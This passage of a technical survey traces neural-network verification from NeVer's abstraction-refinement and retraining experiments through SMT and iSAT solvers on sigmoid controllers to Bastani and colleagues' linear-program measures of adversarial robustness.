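They first tested this by hand. They took the first spurious counterexample NeVer had found while checking ±0.575 m and looked up the correct position in the simulator. They then added this example to the training set and trained a new network, which NeVer proved safe within ±0.400 m. For comparison, they trained ten other networks, each with one random example added instead. The tightest ranges they could prove for these ran from ±0.47 m to ±0.60 m.

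At the chosen input, the original network predicted 0.484 m, while the simulator gave 0.17 m, an error more than twice as large as any in cross-validation. The prediction was within ±0.575 m, so the counterexample was spurious for that query, but the prediction was still far outside the range that Pulina and Tacchella wanted.

In a second round, Pulina and Tacchella kept the first new example and added another from the second loop of the check. The resulting network was safe within ±0.355 m, almost the desired range. Ten new controls, each trained with a random example in place of the second one, had ranges from ±0.40 m to ±0.56 m. In both rounds, the targeted network had a narrower range than all ten controls. If the choice of example made no difference, the probability of this happening in both rounds would be 1 in 121. This is good evidence that the choice mattered for this network and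 data set, though they had no theoretical explanation for the effect.

The controls also show that retraining can be unstable. In the second round, every control added one more random example to training data that had produced a network safe within ±0.40 m, yet some of the new networks were safe only within much wider limits. Each new network needs its own proof because, as Pulina and Tacchella acknowledged, adding an example and retraining can lose a safety range that NeVer had already proved.

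Manual repair requires the correct answer for every added input, which is often unavailable. Pulina and Tacchella automated repair by using the network's own output as the label. After each spurious counterexample, the modified loop divides p by r, adds the input and the network's output to the training data, and trains a new network. Because the counterexample is spurious, this output lies within the thresholds, so training on it tends to keep the next network within them too.

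This brought the proved range down to ±0.450 m, about 28% wider than desired, in three loops and 3.11 seconds. At ±0.425 m, NeVer still found a real violation after 13 loops and almost 25 seconds. Repairing without refining the abstraction, with p fixed at 0.5, took 36 loops and 59.12 seconds to prove ±0.450 m. By then the added examples amounted to about a quarter of the original training set, and Pulina and Tacchella considered the risk of overfitting high.

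The evidence for automated repair is weaker than for manual repair. Pulina and Tacchella ran no random controls for it, and each pair of thresholds led to a different series of networks, so the results do not describe one network that gradually became safer. Using the network's own outputs as labels can also preserve its mistakes. In a run at ±0.575 m, for instance, the next network would have been trained to predict 0.484 m for an input whose correct position was 0.17 m. The paper does not report the prediction error of the repaired networks, so it is unclear whether they became more accurate or only stayed within a narrower range. The loop also stops at the first real violation, so it never trains on the inputs that prove a network unsafe.

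### Kuper's criticisms

The computer scientist Lindsey Kuper discussed the paper in a blog post, *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016). One of her objections was that the case study was small. Even the beginners' tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, used 60,000 training examples with 784 input values each, and training a leading image classifier could take days or weeks. Automated repair, which retrains the network after every false alarm, would be impractical at that scale.

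As Kuper noted, NeVer can still verify a network without repairing it, which requires no retraining. She added that HySAT had two faster successors, one reportedly faster than the other by one to two orders of magnitude. The criticism about scale still stands, however, because a hundredfold speed-up would not have offset even the second tenfold reduction of p in the robot-arm study. Pulina and Tacchella (2011) themselves reported in *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* that such encodings were hard for the leading solvers of the time.

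Kuper also found the property "kind of boring". Anyone who needs an output within a range can add a final step that clamps it, replacing any value outside the range with the nearest limit. For the range property alone, clamping takes less computation than NeVer and gives a stronger guarantee, since it works for a network of any size.

Clamping does not correct the prediction. At the input where the network predicted 0.484 m, a clamp would return 0.350 m, still 0.18 m from the correct position. A counterexample from NeVer at least shows the engineer where the network goes wrong. But a proof from NeVer does not show that predictions are correct either, since a network that always outputs zero would pass all these range checks. The better answer to Kuper is that the method can check other properties, such as a linear condition that compares several outputs, which clamping each output separately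 cannot generally enforce. Kuper noticed that a follow-up paper by Pulina and Tacchella considered "local safety", which requires inputs close to a training example to produce outputs close to that example's.

Kuper also doubted the choice of task, because the position of a robot arm's tip can be calculated from its joint angles by geometry, without a network. That is a fair criticism of the case study as an application, but the known function was useful in the experiment because it supplied the correct labels for manual repair and made it possible to measure how wrong the network was at its weak spot. She also wondered what safety could mean for a network that classifies inputs instead of predicting a number. One answer is to check whether a wrong class can outscore the right one, as in the earlier queries for the digit classifier.

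### Abstraction refinement after 2020

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2020) later used abstraction refinement to shrink ReLU networks. It replaces the network with a smaller one whose output is at least as large for every allowed input, so if the smaller network never exceeds a limit, neither does the original. NeVer kept all the neurons and approximated their activation functions, whereas this method merges neurons and keeps the ReLUs exact.

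Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) describe such a merge in *Abstraction and Refinement*. The method first splits hidden neurons where necessary, so that raising the value of any one neuron either always raises the final output or always lowers it. This at most doubles the network's size. The method can then merge two output-raising neurons. The merged neuron takes the larger of the two original weights for each incoming connection, the larger bias, and the sum of the original weights for each outgoing connection. If the incoming values are not negative, as they always are from a ReLU layer, the merged neuron's value is at least as large as either original's, so the output cannot fall. For output-lowering neurons, the method takes the smaller incoming weights and bias instead.

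Abstraction reduces accuracy. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) gives an example in which a small network outputs −6 for a certain input, but the abstract network produced by two merges outputs 6. Checking whether the output can reach 2 would then produce a false alarm at this input. A partly refined network, larger than the merged one but smaller than the original, outputs 1 and removes the alarm.

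This approach refines the abstraction by splitting merged neurons again, using the spurious counterexample to choose which ones. It avoids NeVer's termination problem because there are only finitely many merges to undo, and undoing them all restores a network equivalent to the original. If the underlying verifier is complete, so is the whole procedure, even when the output exactly reaches its limit.

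Elboher and colleagues combined their method with Marabou, a verifier for ReLU networks, and reported that this significantly improved Marabou's performance. Liu and colleagues added a second way to simplify the network, replacing a neuron with a constant equal to its upper or lower bound. They also kept refining the abstraction until the given counterexample disappeared. Their tool, NARv, cut verification time by up to 86.3% with Marabou and up to 78.0% with Planet, and ran 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the 2020 method. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) combines abstraction with checkable proofs. Marabou produces a proof about the abstract network, and a separate proof shows that this network over-approximates the original.

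Using counterexamples to guide refinement does not always help. Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, tried it in NeVer2, the successor to NeVer. They chose nine cases in which a network from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, satisfied a property but a coarse analysis had failed to prove it. Their method searched for an input whose real output came close to the forbidden region, estimated how much each neuron contributed to that output, and treated six neurons exactly on the next attempt. An existing method in NeVer2, which also treated six neurons exactly but chose them by the size of their approximation error, proved all nine cases. Because the counterexample search is random, Demarchi and Guidotti ran two versions of their method ten times on each case. Each version succeeded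 every time on only four cases and never on at least two. They think the older method did better because it selected neurons one layer at a time, after taking into account the refinements in earlier layers.

The current tools keep NeVer's aim of combining training with verification, but few of its original techniques. The prototype in *NeVer 2.0* (2020) still repaired networks by retraining them on counterexamples and, according to Demarchi and Guidotti, left the verification to external tools such as Marabou. NeVer2 now has its own verification library, pyNeVer, and a graphical interface for engineers with little experience of verification. In *NeVer2* (2024), Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues describe algorithms for ReLU and sigmoid networks. In their tests, NeVer2 was slower in most cases than α,β-CROWN, which had won the three previous annual competitions for neural-network verifiers,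 but faster than NNV, which uses algorithms similar to NeVer2's. It also handled some tasks that neither of the others could.

NeVer2 entered the competition in 2024 with a version limited to feed-forward ReLU networks. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), this version first computes bounds to find which ReLUs can change phase within the allowed inputs. If the resulting over-approximation overlaps the forbidden outputs, it looks for a real counterexample. If it finds none, it splits one of those ReLUs into its two phases and continues the search.

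## SMT solvers on sigmoid networks, 2011 to 2015

NeVer used only one solver, HySAT, which could take a day on a network of three hidden neurons if the boxes were fine enough. In 2011 and 2012, Pulina and Tacchella tried other solvers on similar problems. In 2015, a group at the University of Freiburg dropped the boxes and gave a solver the sigmoid itself, in a network that controls a moving cart.

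### The comparisons of 2011 and 2012

Any SMT solver for linear arithmetic can check the constraints that NeVer's boxes produce. Pulina and Tacchella's 2011 comparison cites the solvers CVC3, HySAT, MathSAT and Yices. They published a larger evaluation, *Challenging SMT Solvers to Verify Neural Networks*, in 2012. According to Urban and Miné, its networks had up to 20 hidden neurons, and Yices was the best candidate.

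The follow-up also used new robot data. According to Kuper, the inputs were the positions and velocities of a robot's joints, and the outputs were internal forces and torques. These outputs depend on gravity, the arm's inertia and Coriolis forces, so the function is much harder to work out by hand than the one for arm-tip position in the 2010 study.

The 2010 study had checked only global safety, which requires the output to stay between two thresholds for every allowed input. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* lists two of the conditions that the 2012 paper added, local invariance and global sensitivity. The first corresponds to the "local safety" that Kuper noticed. For a training example with input x* and correct output y*, one can write it as

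if |xᵢ − xᵢ*| ≤ ε for every input i, then |ν(x) − y*| ≤ δ

where ν is the network and the user chooses ε and δ. Clamping the output to a fixed range cannot enforce this rule, because the permitted range changes from one example to the next. Global sensitivity, in the usual sense of the term, compares any two allowed inputs x and x′:

if |xᵢ − xᵢ′| ≤ ε for every input i, then |ν(x) − ν(x′)| ≤ δ

This query is harder because neither input is fixed. The solver needs a copy of the network for each input, which doubles the number of neurons.

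The largest networks in the 2012 evaluation had about 20 hidden neurons, according to Urban and Miné. Later papers often cite the evaluation as proof that SMT solvers cannot handle more, but the solvers did not necessarily fail at that size. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, which Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote, gives a less precise figure for these early attempts, putting the number of activation functions "in the order of tens", and adds that the encoding hardly scales to the deep networks in use by 2018.

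A better solver could not have raised the limit on network size very far, as a rough count shows. With NeVer's coarsest setting, p = 0.5, ten boxes cover each sigmoid, so three hidden neurons have at most 1,000 combinations of boxes and 20 have at most 10²⁰. Extra neurons also loosen the abstraction, because the errors of all the hidden neurons add up at the output. If the output weights are of similar size, a network with 20 hidden neurons needs boxes about seven times narrower than one with three for the same accuracy.

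Local safety should be easier to prove. If the inputs can change so little that each neuron's weighted sum stays within an interval of width 0.5, each neuron can reach at most two boxes. For 20 neurons, that leaves at most about a million combinations before the solver rules any out.

### Interval constraint propagation

In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues used iSAT3, a successor to HySAT that accepts exponentials, sines and cosines. iSAT3 uses interval constraint propagation, which keeps an interval for every variable and repeatedly removes values that cannot satisfy at least one constraint.

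The solver first breaks each formula into primitive constraints with one operation each. For a neuron with weighted sum z and output a, the sigmoid becomes

t = −z, e = exp(t), s = 1 + e, a · s = 1

Suppose z lies between −1 and 1, and the rest of the query requires a to lie between 0.6 and 1. Working forwards, the solver finds that e lies between 0.37 and 2.72 and s between 1.37 and 3.72, so a cannot exceed 0.73. Working backwards from a ≥ 0.6, it finds that s is at most 1.67, e at most 0.67 and t at most −0.41. So z must be at least 0.41, which shrinks its interval from [−1, 1] to [0.41, 1].

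Thrun's validity interval analysis also worked forwards and backwards, but it used a linear program for each layer, whereas iSAT3 treats each operation separately. iSAT3 makes up for this by searching. When it can't shrink any interval further, it splits one and tries one part. If an interval becomes empty, it adds a clause and backtracks as in DPLL(T), except that a single search handles both the Boolean and the arithmetic reasoning.

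Propagation can go on for a very long time. For example, the constraints a = x and a = x + 0.001, with both variables between 0 and 1, contradict each other, but each round of propagation moves the bounds by only 0.001, so the proof takes hundreds of rounds. In other cases the intervals shrink forever without becoming empty. iSAT3 therefore discards any new bound that improves too little on the old one, and it does not split intervals below a minimum width.

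These cut-offs make the solver incomplete. Like dReal, it may end with a "candidate solution", a small box that may or may not contain a solution. Its UNSAT answers remain sound because it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

### A controller in a loop

The Freiburg group tested iSAT3 on the cart-pole system, or inverted pendulum, a standard exercise in control theory. A pole is loosely attached to a cart, which must move to a certain part of its rail without the pole falling. The system's state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A trained network with two hidden layers of sigmoid neurons takes these four numbers and outputs the force to apply to the cart.

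A limit on the force would not show that the pole stays up, because each force changes the state that the network receives next. Scheibler and colleagues therefore used bounded model checking, which checks whether a system can reach a given set of states in a fixed number of steps. It unrolls the loop by writing out a separate copy of the constraints for every step:

Fₜ = N(sₜ) and sₜ₊₁ = G(sₜ, Fₜ), for t = 0, 1, ..., k − 1

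Here sₜ is the state after t steps, N is the network, Fₜ is the force, and G describes how the cart and pole move over the next 20 milliseconds. The query also requires s₀ to be an allowed starting state and sₖ to be a forbidden one. An UNSAT result then proves that the system cannot be in a forbidden state after k steps, but it does not rule out a forbidden state later.

The query for ten steps contains ten copies of the network, though it covers only a fifth of a second. The physics makes up an even larger part of the query. iSAT3 does not accept differential equations, so the group approximated them with the standard Runge–Kutta method, as did the simulator used to train the network. This method divides each 20-millisecond step into ten smaller ones and calculates the accelerations four times in each. Written out in full, it produced more than 400 constraints. Any proof is therefore about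 the simulated cart, and would apply to the differential equations only with a bound on the approximation error.

### When a variable appears twice

Loops like this are hard for interval reasoning because the state affects its own successor by two routes: directly, and through the force that the network chooses. A cart with one state variable x is enough to show the problem. Suppose its controller is a single neuron that pushes the cart back towards zero:

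u = 2σ(x) − 1 and x′ = x − u

If x lies between −1 and 1, u lies between −0.46 and 0.46. Interval subtraction gives x′ a range of −1.46 to 1.46 because it pairs the largest x with the smallest u, which never occur together. At x = 1, u is 0.46 and x′ is 0.54, so the true range is −0.54 to 0.54.

| Steps | Range from intervals | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.46 | ±0.54 |
| 2 | ±2.09 | ±0.28 |
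| 3 | ±2.86 | ±0.14 |

The controller brings the cart closer to zero from every starting point, but the intervals do not rule out that it drives the cart away.

Splitting the range of x reduces the error. For x between 0 and 1, the solver computes that x′ lies between −0.46 and 1. The other half is the mirror image, so together they give ±1 instead of ±1.46, and finer splits come closer to the true ±0.54. But the error grows again with every step, so longer runs need finer splits, and the real cart-pole system has four state variables to split.

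If the controller were linear, say u = 0.5x, a linear arithmetic solver would avoid the problem by simplifying x − 0.5x to 0.5x, but it cannot simplify x − σ(x) this way.

Working backwards through a network, from outputs to inputs, is harder still. Scheibler and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the nested exponentials. Where the sigmoid is nearly flat, a narrow range of outputs corresponds to a wide range of inputs. For instance, outputs from 0.99 to 0.999 come from weighted sums between 4.6 and 6.9. A bound on a sum may also fail to narrow the range of any individual term. If ten terms each lie between 0 and 1 and their total is at most 5, any one of them could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

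### Five new operations for iSAT3

The direct translation of the cart-pole system ran very slowly, and the group traced this to two features of the solver, one of which was its rule of discarding small improvements to bounds. Each discarded bound leaves a wider interval, which can force more splitting later, but keeping them all would have filled the solver with millions of bounds.

The other was the order of the calculations. Suppose the constraints are h₁ = x + h₂ and h₂ = x², and the interval for x has just changed. If the solver updates h₁ first, it uses the old interval for h₂ and has to update h₁ again once h₂ has changed. The translated system had hundreds of constraints like these. Sorting them in advance would not have been enough, because the solver works through them in both directions.

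Scheibler and colleagues added five operations to iSAT3, one that computes the network's force and four that compute the next values of the state variables. Each operation performs a whole calculation without exposing its intermediate results to the search, so the search handles only five variables per step, the four state variables and the force.

They tested two properties, with limits of 900 seconds and 8,000 megabytes of memory. The "simple" property concerns the states the system can reach from a given range of starting states, and mostly requires forward reasoning. The "complex" property concerns whether the system can reach a particular set of states, and requires much more backward reasoning.

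| Property | Steps | Direct translation (s) | With new operations (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 2.07 | 0.34 |
| Simple | 3 | 660.12 | 0.40 |
| Simple | 10 | out of memory | 0.70 |
| Simple | 500 | out of memory | 75.32 |
| Complex | 1 | 6.06 | 0.41 |
| Complex | 2 | 78.04 | 0.48 |
| Complex | 3 | timeout | 0.98 |
| Complex | 10 | timeout | 1.74 |

For three steps of the simple property, the number of variables inside the solver fell from 187,804 to 361 and the solving time fell by a factor of about 1,650. The longest run, 500 steps, covers ten seconds of simulated movement. It needed 1,024 bits of precision because rounding errors build up over so many interval operations. Higher precision does not reduce the loss caused by repeated variables, which would occur even in exact arithmetic.

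Scheibler and colleagues wrote that they could still handle only very basic safety properties and rather small numbers of steps. In their experiments, all the long runs were for the simple property, and runs for the complex one stopped at ten steps. They were also looking into methods based on Lyapunov's stability theory, which can show that a system remains stable indefinitely.

Ehlers later cited this study as showing that verification was already challenging for networks with 26 nodes, a number that Scheibler and colleagues do not give. The figure is misleading as a limit on network size, because the study is better evidence about control loops than about how large a network a solver can verify. For a single step, even the direct translation took only two seconds for one property and six for the other. The time rose steeply when the query repeated the network and the physics for further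 steps, and it fell when the group changed how the solver handled those steps without changing the network.

### The same approach on newer solvers

In *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of representing a sigmoid in the related solver iSAT. They built a dedicated operation that applies the sigmoid or its inverse directly to an interval's endpoints. The other two methods were composing the sigmoid from exponentials and basic arithmetic, as in the direct translation of 2015, and enclosing it in boxes of width 0.5, much like NeVer's.

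Grundt and colleagues trained 16 networks, with 24 to 500 hidden neurons, to decide when a train needs to brake for another train ahead. Of 64 queries, iSAT finished 36 within four hours using the dedicated sigmoid operation, 32 using the composed sigmoid and 26 using the boxes. For one query, iSAT proved the property for two networks with each of the first two methods and for none with the boxes. Grundt and colleagues suspect that the boxes' many cases per neuron make the Boolean part of the search much harder.

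For iSAT, at least, the boxes were therefore harder to handle than the real sigmoid, though Pulina and Tacchella had expected the opposite in 2010. This may not be true of solvers such as Yices, which specialise in linear constraints.

A stricter rule required the network to advise braking whenever the gap was under 400 metres and the speed was between 20 and 80 metres per second. An improved version of iSAT proved this for six of the 16 networks with the dedicated sigmoid operation and for two with the composed sigmoid. The largest of the six had 200 hidden neurons, ten times as many as the largest networks in the 2012 comparison.

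Grundt and colleagues also tested two classifiers of handwritten digits, with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons. They took 20 images, let each pixel vary by up to 1% of its range, and ran one query on each network for each of the nine wrong digits. With the dedicated operation, iSAT proved 119 of the 360 queries and timed out on the other 241. Verifying an image on one network requires proving all nine queries, so iSAT fully verified at most 13 of the 40 image-network pairs. These networks are far larger than the cart-pole controller, but the small input ranges keep the intervals narrow, and the queries contain no loop where errors could build up.

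Pulina returned to general-purpose solvers in 2023. In *Verifying Neural Networks with Non-Linear SMT Solvers*, Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023) examined whether solvers that accept non-linear constraints could handle exact sigmoids in computer-vision networks. *Verifying Neural Networks with SMT* (2023), by the same three researchers, also concerns computer vision.

Results from the same year on much smaller networks show how difficult exact sigmoids remained. These networks predicted two temperatures and the torque of an electric motor from nine inputs. The queries resembled local safety, testing whether a small change to the inputs could move an output by more than a set amount. With an hour for each query, each of four solvers settled at least 26 of 30 queries about ReLU networks. Only cvc5 and MathSAT accept the exponential function, which the sigmoid and the similar hyperbolic tangent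 need. On the 60 queries with these functions, cvc5 solved none, and MathSAT was consistently successful only on the smallest networks, which had one layer of 16 neurons or two layers of 16 and 8. Those sizes are close to the 20 hidden neurons of 2012, although MathSAT worked with the exact functions instead of boxes around them.

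## Adversarial examples and the linear programs of Bastani and colleagues (2016)

The networks in the early case studies predicted quantities such as a position, a torque or a force, for which an engineer could state safe limits. Image classifiers had no comparable rule to check until researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image could change its label. They could then check whether a classifier kept the same label under such changes.

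### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and people often could not tell them from the originals. One test used MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 made a network misclassify every image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, yet about half still received the correct label.

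Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a much faster method, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that does. When each pixel was changed by 0.25, one MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

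Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks were vulnerable because they were too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme non-linearity. A weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, can change by εmn if every input changes by ε with the same sign as its weight. For 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and changes of 0.02, that is about 1.57. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the sum typically changes by only about 0.06. This would explain why carefully chosen changes do so much more damage than noise.

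### A rule that needs no definition of a "3"

We can require a classifier that labels an image as a 3 to give the same label to every image that looks practically the same, even though nobody can define a 3 in terms of pixels. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that a small perturbation cannot change what an image shows. Goodfellow and colleagues argued more specifically that a classifier has no good reason to react to differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, because digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard them.

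The formal version of this demand is local robustness. A classifier f is robust at a chosen input x\* up to a distance ε if

f(x) = f(x\*) for every x with ‖x − x\*‖∞ ≤ ε

where ‖x − x\*‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value. The allowed inputs therefore form a box around x\*, which a solver can describe with two linear constraints per pixel. A violation is an input in the box for which another label scores at least as high as the original one.

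NeVer's output-range rule covered every allowed input and required the user to know suitable output limits. Local robustness covers only inputs near a given one, and it needs no numerical limits because it compares the outputs with each other. Both fit the general form used in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019): "if the input is in set X, the output is in set Y".

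Unlike the "local safety" rule of 2012, robustness uses the network's own label for x\* as its reference, so the user does not have to know the right answer. The drawback is that a network can be robust and wrong, for example if it labels an image of a 3, and every image nearby, as an 8.

Later verifiers adopted robustness in different forms. DLV used its own version, and Katz and colleagues checked robustness on aircraft networks alongside rules specific to collision avoidance.

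### Three measures of robustness

In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani and colleagues (2016) wanted a fair way to compare the robustness of networks. Researchers usually tried to make a network more robust by generating adversarial examples with some algorithm, adding them to the training data and retraining. They then tested the new network with the same algorithm. If the algorithm found fewer adversarial examples than before, the network might have become more robust, or it might only have learned to resist that algorithm.

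Their basic measure is pointwise robustness, the distance from x\* to the nearest input with a different label:

ρ(f, x\*) = inf{ε ≥ 0 : f is not robust at x\* up to distance ε}

They built two statistics on it for a whole population of inputs. Both use a threshold ε beyond which adversarial examples no longer matter.

- Adversarial frequency is the probability that a random input has an adversarial example within the threshold: φ(f, ε) = Pr[ρ(f, x\*) ≤ ε].
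- Adversarial severity is the average distance to the nearest adversarial example among those inputs: μ(f, ε) = E[ρ(f, x\*) | ρ(f, x\*) ≤ ε]. A smaller number is worse.

Suppose five images have pointwise robustness 4, 10, 16, 30 and 50, and the threshold is 20. Three of these values are below the threshold, so the frequency is 60%. The severity is the average of those three values, which is 10.

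In the published NIPS reviews of *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), a reviewer pointed out that severity can misrepresent progress. If retraining raises the second and third values in the example to 25 and 28 and leaves the rest unchanged, the network has clearly improved. The frequency falls to 20%, but the severity worsens from 10 to 4 because only the worst image still counts. Averaging the smaller of ρ and ε over all the images would avoid this problem, since that average rises from 14 to 16.8. Bastani and colleagues considered frequency the more important of their two statistics, and they also plotted how many images had adversarial examples within each distance.

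### From a constraint system to a linear program

To calculate ρ, Bastani and colleagues first wrote the whole network as constraints. Each fully connected layer becomes a set of linear equations. Each ReLU with input z and output a becomes an "or", or disjunction:

(z < 0 and a = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and a = z)

Further inequalities require a chosen wrong label ℓ to score at least as high as every other label. For each ℓ, we find the smallest ε for which all the constraints have a solution within distance ε of x\*. The pointwise robustness is the minimum of these values over all wrong labels.

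So far the method is exact, but Bastani and colleagues regarded the problem as typically intractable. They therefore ran the network once on x\*, recorded the phase of every ReLU, and kept only the side of each "or" that was true there:

- if the ReLU is inactive at x\*, the constraints are z ≤ 0 and a = 0;
- if it is active at x\*, they are z ≥ 0 and a = z.

(The formula in the paper swaps the two outputs, apparently by mistake, and a reviewer noticed an error there.) Max-pooling layers pass on the largest value in each group, and Bastani and colleagues treated them the same way, by fixing which value is the largest.

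With no "or" left, minimising ε is an ordinary linear program. It covers the part of the input space where every ReLU keeps the phase it has at x\*, which is called the linear region of x\* because the network computes a single linear function there. Bastani and colleagues chose this region because Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that linearity causes adversarial examples. They simplified further by searching for only the wrong label with the second-highest score at x\*.

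They called this a convex restriction and described it as roughly the opposite of a convex relaxation. A relaxation adds behaviour that the network cannot produce, while a restriction leaves out some that it can. Any adversarial example found this way is therefore genuine, but if the search finds none, the rest of the box may still contain some.

### Adding constraints only when needed

The linear program for a large network contains an inequality for every ReLU, but most do not affect the answer. In an example with eight hidden neurons, Bastani and colleagues found that only two of the inequalities limited the linear region.

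Their solver therefore starts with only the equations. It finds the best solution, adds the inequalities that the solution violates, and solves again. Leaving out constraints can never raise the minimum, so once a solution satisfies all the inequalities, it is also optimal for the full program. The number of inequalities is finite, so the process always ends, though in the worst case the solver adds them all.

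On the MNIST network, this cut the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds, and it gives the same answer as the full linear program.

### What the restriction misses

An example with a single ReLU shows how the linear program can overlook a nearer adversarial example. Suppose a network has one input x and scores two labels, A and B:

h = max(0, x − 1), y_A = x + 10, y_B = 12h

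At x\* = 0, the ReLU is inactive and the scores are 10 for A and 0 for B, so the label is A. The restriction keeps h = 0 and x ≤ 1. There, B can match A only if 0 ≥ x + 10. The nearest solution is x = −10, so the method computes a robustness of 10.

When x > 1, the ReLU is active and y_B = 12x − 12. The two scores are equal at x = 2, and B's score is higher beyond that. The true robustness is therefore 2, a fifth of the reported value. An exact verifier would also solve the linear program for the active phase and take the smaller of the two answers.

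The search covers only part of the inputs, so its estimate is never lower than the true distance. The estimated adversarial frequency is therefore never too high for the inputs tested. Considering one wrong label instead of all of them can further raise the distance estimate and lower the frequency estimate.

The same example shows that the method is unsound if used as a verifier. Suppose the rule is that the label stays A for all x between −5 and 5. The network breaks this rule at x = 3, but the linear program's nearest adversarial example is at −10, outside the range. Liu, Strong and colleagues state that all the methods in their survey are sound and describe this one only as incomplete. However, their implementation reports that a property "holds" when the solution lies outside the allowed range, so it would wrongly report that this rule holds.

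Bastani and colleagues called their result an approximation and stated that it overestimates robustness. One reviewer objected that smaller adversarial changes could exist outside the searched region, and another that a network may behave almost linearly over a much larger area than the one where it is exactly linear. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) also describes the method as an approximation, in contrast to its own exact encoding, which covers a different class of networks.

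Comparing two distances can sometimes turn the restricted search into a proof. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) compares the distance to the nearest adversarial example inside the region with the distance to the region's border. If the adversarial example is closer, no adversarial example outside the region can be nearer, so the answer is exact. In the example above, the border is at distance 1 and the adversarial example at distance 10, so the true robustness lies between 1 and 10. Solving a linear program in the neighbouring region, across the border, then finds x = 2. No further borders remain, so 2 is the exact answer. Real networks have far more regions, and the 2018 method stopped after checking at most five neighbours. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) solves the problem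 in regions around random points near the best adversarial example found so far, instead of checking every neighbour.

Later evidence also weakened the reason for choosing the linear region. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, calculated exactly where a network changes from one linear piece to another along a straight line. Lines from images to adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method crossed many linear pieces, typically more than lines of the same length in random directions. Along the lines to adversarial examples, the network's slope differed from its slope at the original image by more than 250% on average. Bastani and colleagues did find many adversarial examples in the original region, but these results suggest that a search confined to that region will miss others.

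### The experiments

Bastani and colleagues tested two networks, both far larger than those in the SMT studies. The first was LeNet, a convolutional network for MNIST, with its sigmoids replaced by ReLUs. They compared their linear program with L-BFGS-B, the search algorithm of Szegedy and colleagues, which took about the same time per image. The threshold was 20 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, about 8% of the range.

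Bastani and colleagues also used each algorithm to retrain the network. In each round, they found an adversarial example for every training image, added these examples to the training set and continued training at a reduced rate. NeVer's manual repair in 2010 had worked similarly, but it needed a simulator to provide the correct answer for each new example. Adversarial examples don't need a simulator because, using a heuristic described by Goodfellow and colleagues, each can be given the label of the nearby original.

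| Network | Accuracy (%) | Frequency by L-BFGS-B (%) | Frequency by linear program (%) | Severity by L-BFGS-B | Severity by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08 | 1.32 | 7.15 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Retrained with L-BFGS-B, 1 round | 99.14 | 1.02 | 6.89 | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| Retrained with L-BFGS-B, 2 rounds | 99.15 | 0.99 | 6.97 | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Retrained with linear program, 1 round | 99.17 | 1.18 | 5.40 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
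| Retrained with linear program, 2 rounds | 99.23 | 1.12 | 5.03 | 12.2 | 11.7 |

For the original network, the linear program found adversarial examples for more than five times as many test images as L-BFGS-B did. One reviewer asked why finding more examples should make an estimate less biased. Both algorithms can miss adversarial examples but never report false ones, so they can only underestimate the frequency, and the higher estimate must be closer to the true value.

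The fast gradient sign method did far worse and found an adversarial example for only one of the 10,000 test images. The 89.4% of 2014 came from a different network and changes about three times as large, so the two results do not contradict each other. Bastani and colleagues also found LeNet substantially more robust than most of the networks in earlier work.

The retraining results support Bastani and colleagues' warning about overfitting. Two rounds of retraining with L-BFGS-B examples cut the frequency by 25% when measured with L-BFGS-B, but by less than 3% when measured with the linear program. Two rounds with examples from the linear program cut it by 30% when measured with the linear program and by 15% when measured with L-BFGS-B. The 30% figure is open to the objection they raised against others, since the same algorithm produced the training examples and the measurement. The 15%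 figure is better evidence of a real improvement because L-BFGS-B was not used in that retraining.

Stored images have whole-number brightness values, and rounding an adversarial example to such values often restored the original label. For retraining, Bastani and colleagues therefore required the wrong label to win by a margin of 3.0. L-BFGS-B would have found far fewer examples with that margin, so they lowered it to 0.15 for that method, and 8.3% of its examples on the training set still had rounding errors.

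The second network was a 23-layer "network-in-network" model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The linear program took 10 to 15 seconds per image on an eight-core processor. It found adversarial examples within the threshold for 61.5% of the images, at an average distance of 2.82 brightness levels. One round of retraining reduced this frequency to 59.6% and increased the average distance to 3.88, while accuracy fell from 91.31% to 90.35%. Bastani and colleagues concluded that significant improvement would require new techniques. As a reviewer noted, they did not run L-BFGS-B on this network, so they compared the two algorithms only on MNIST.

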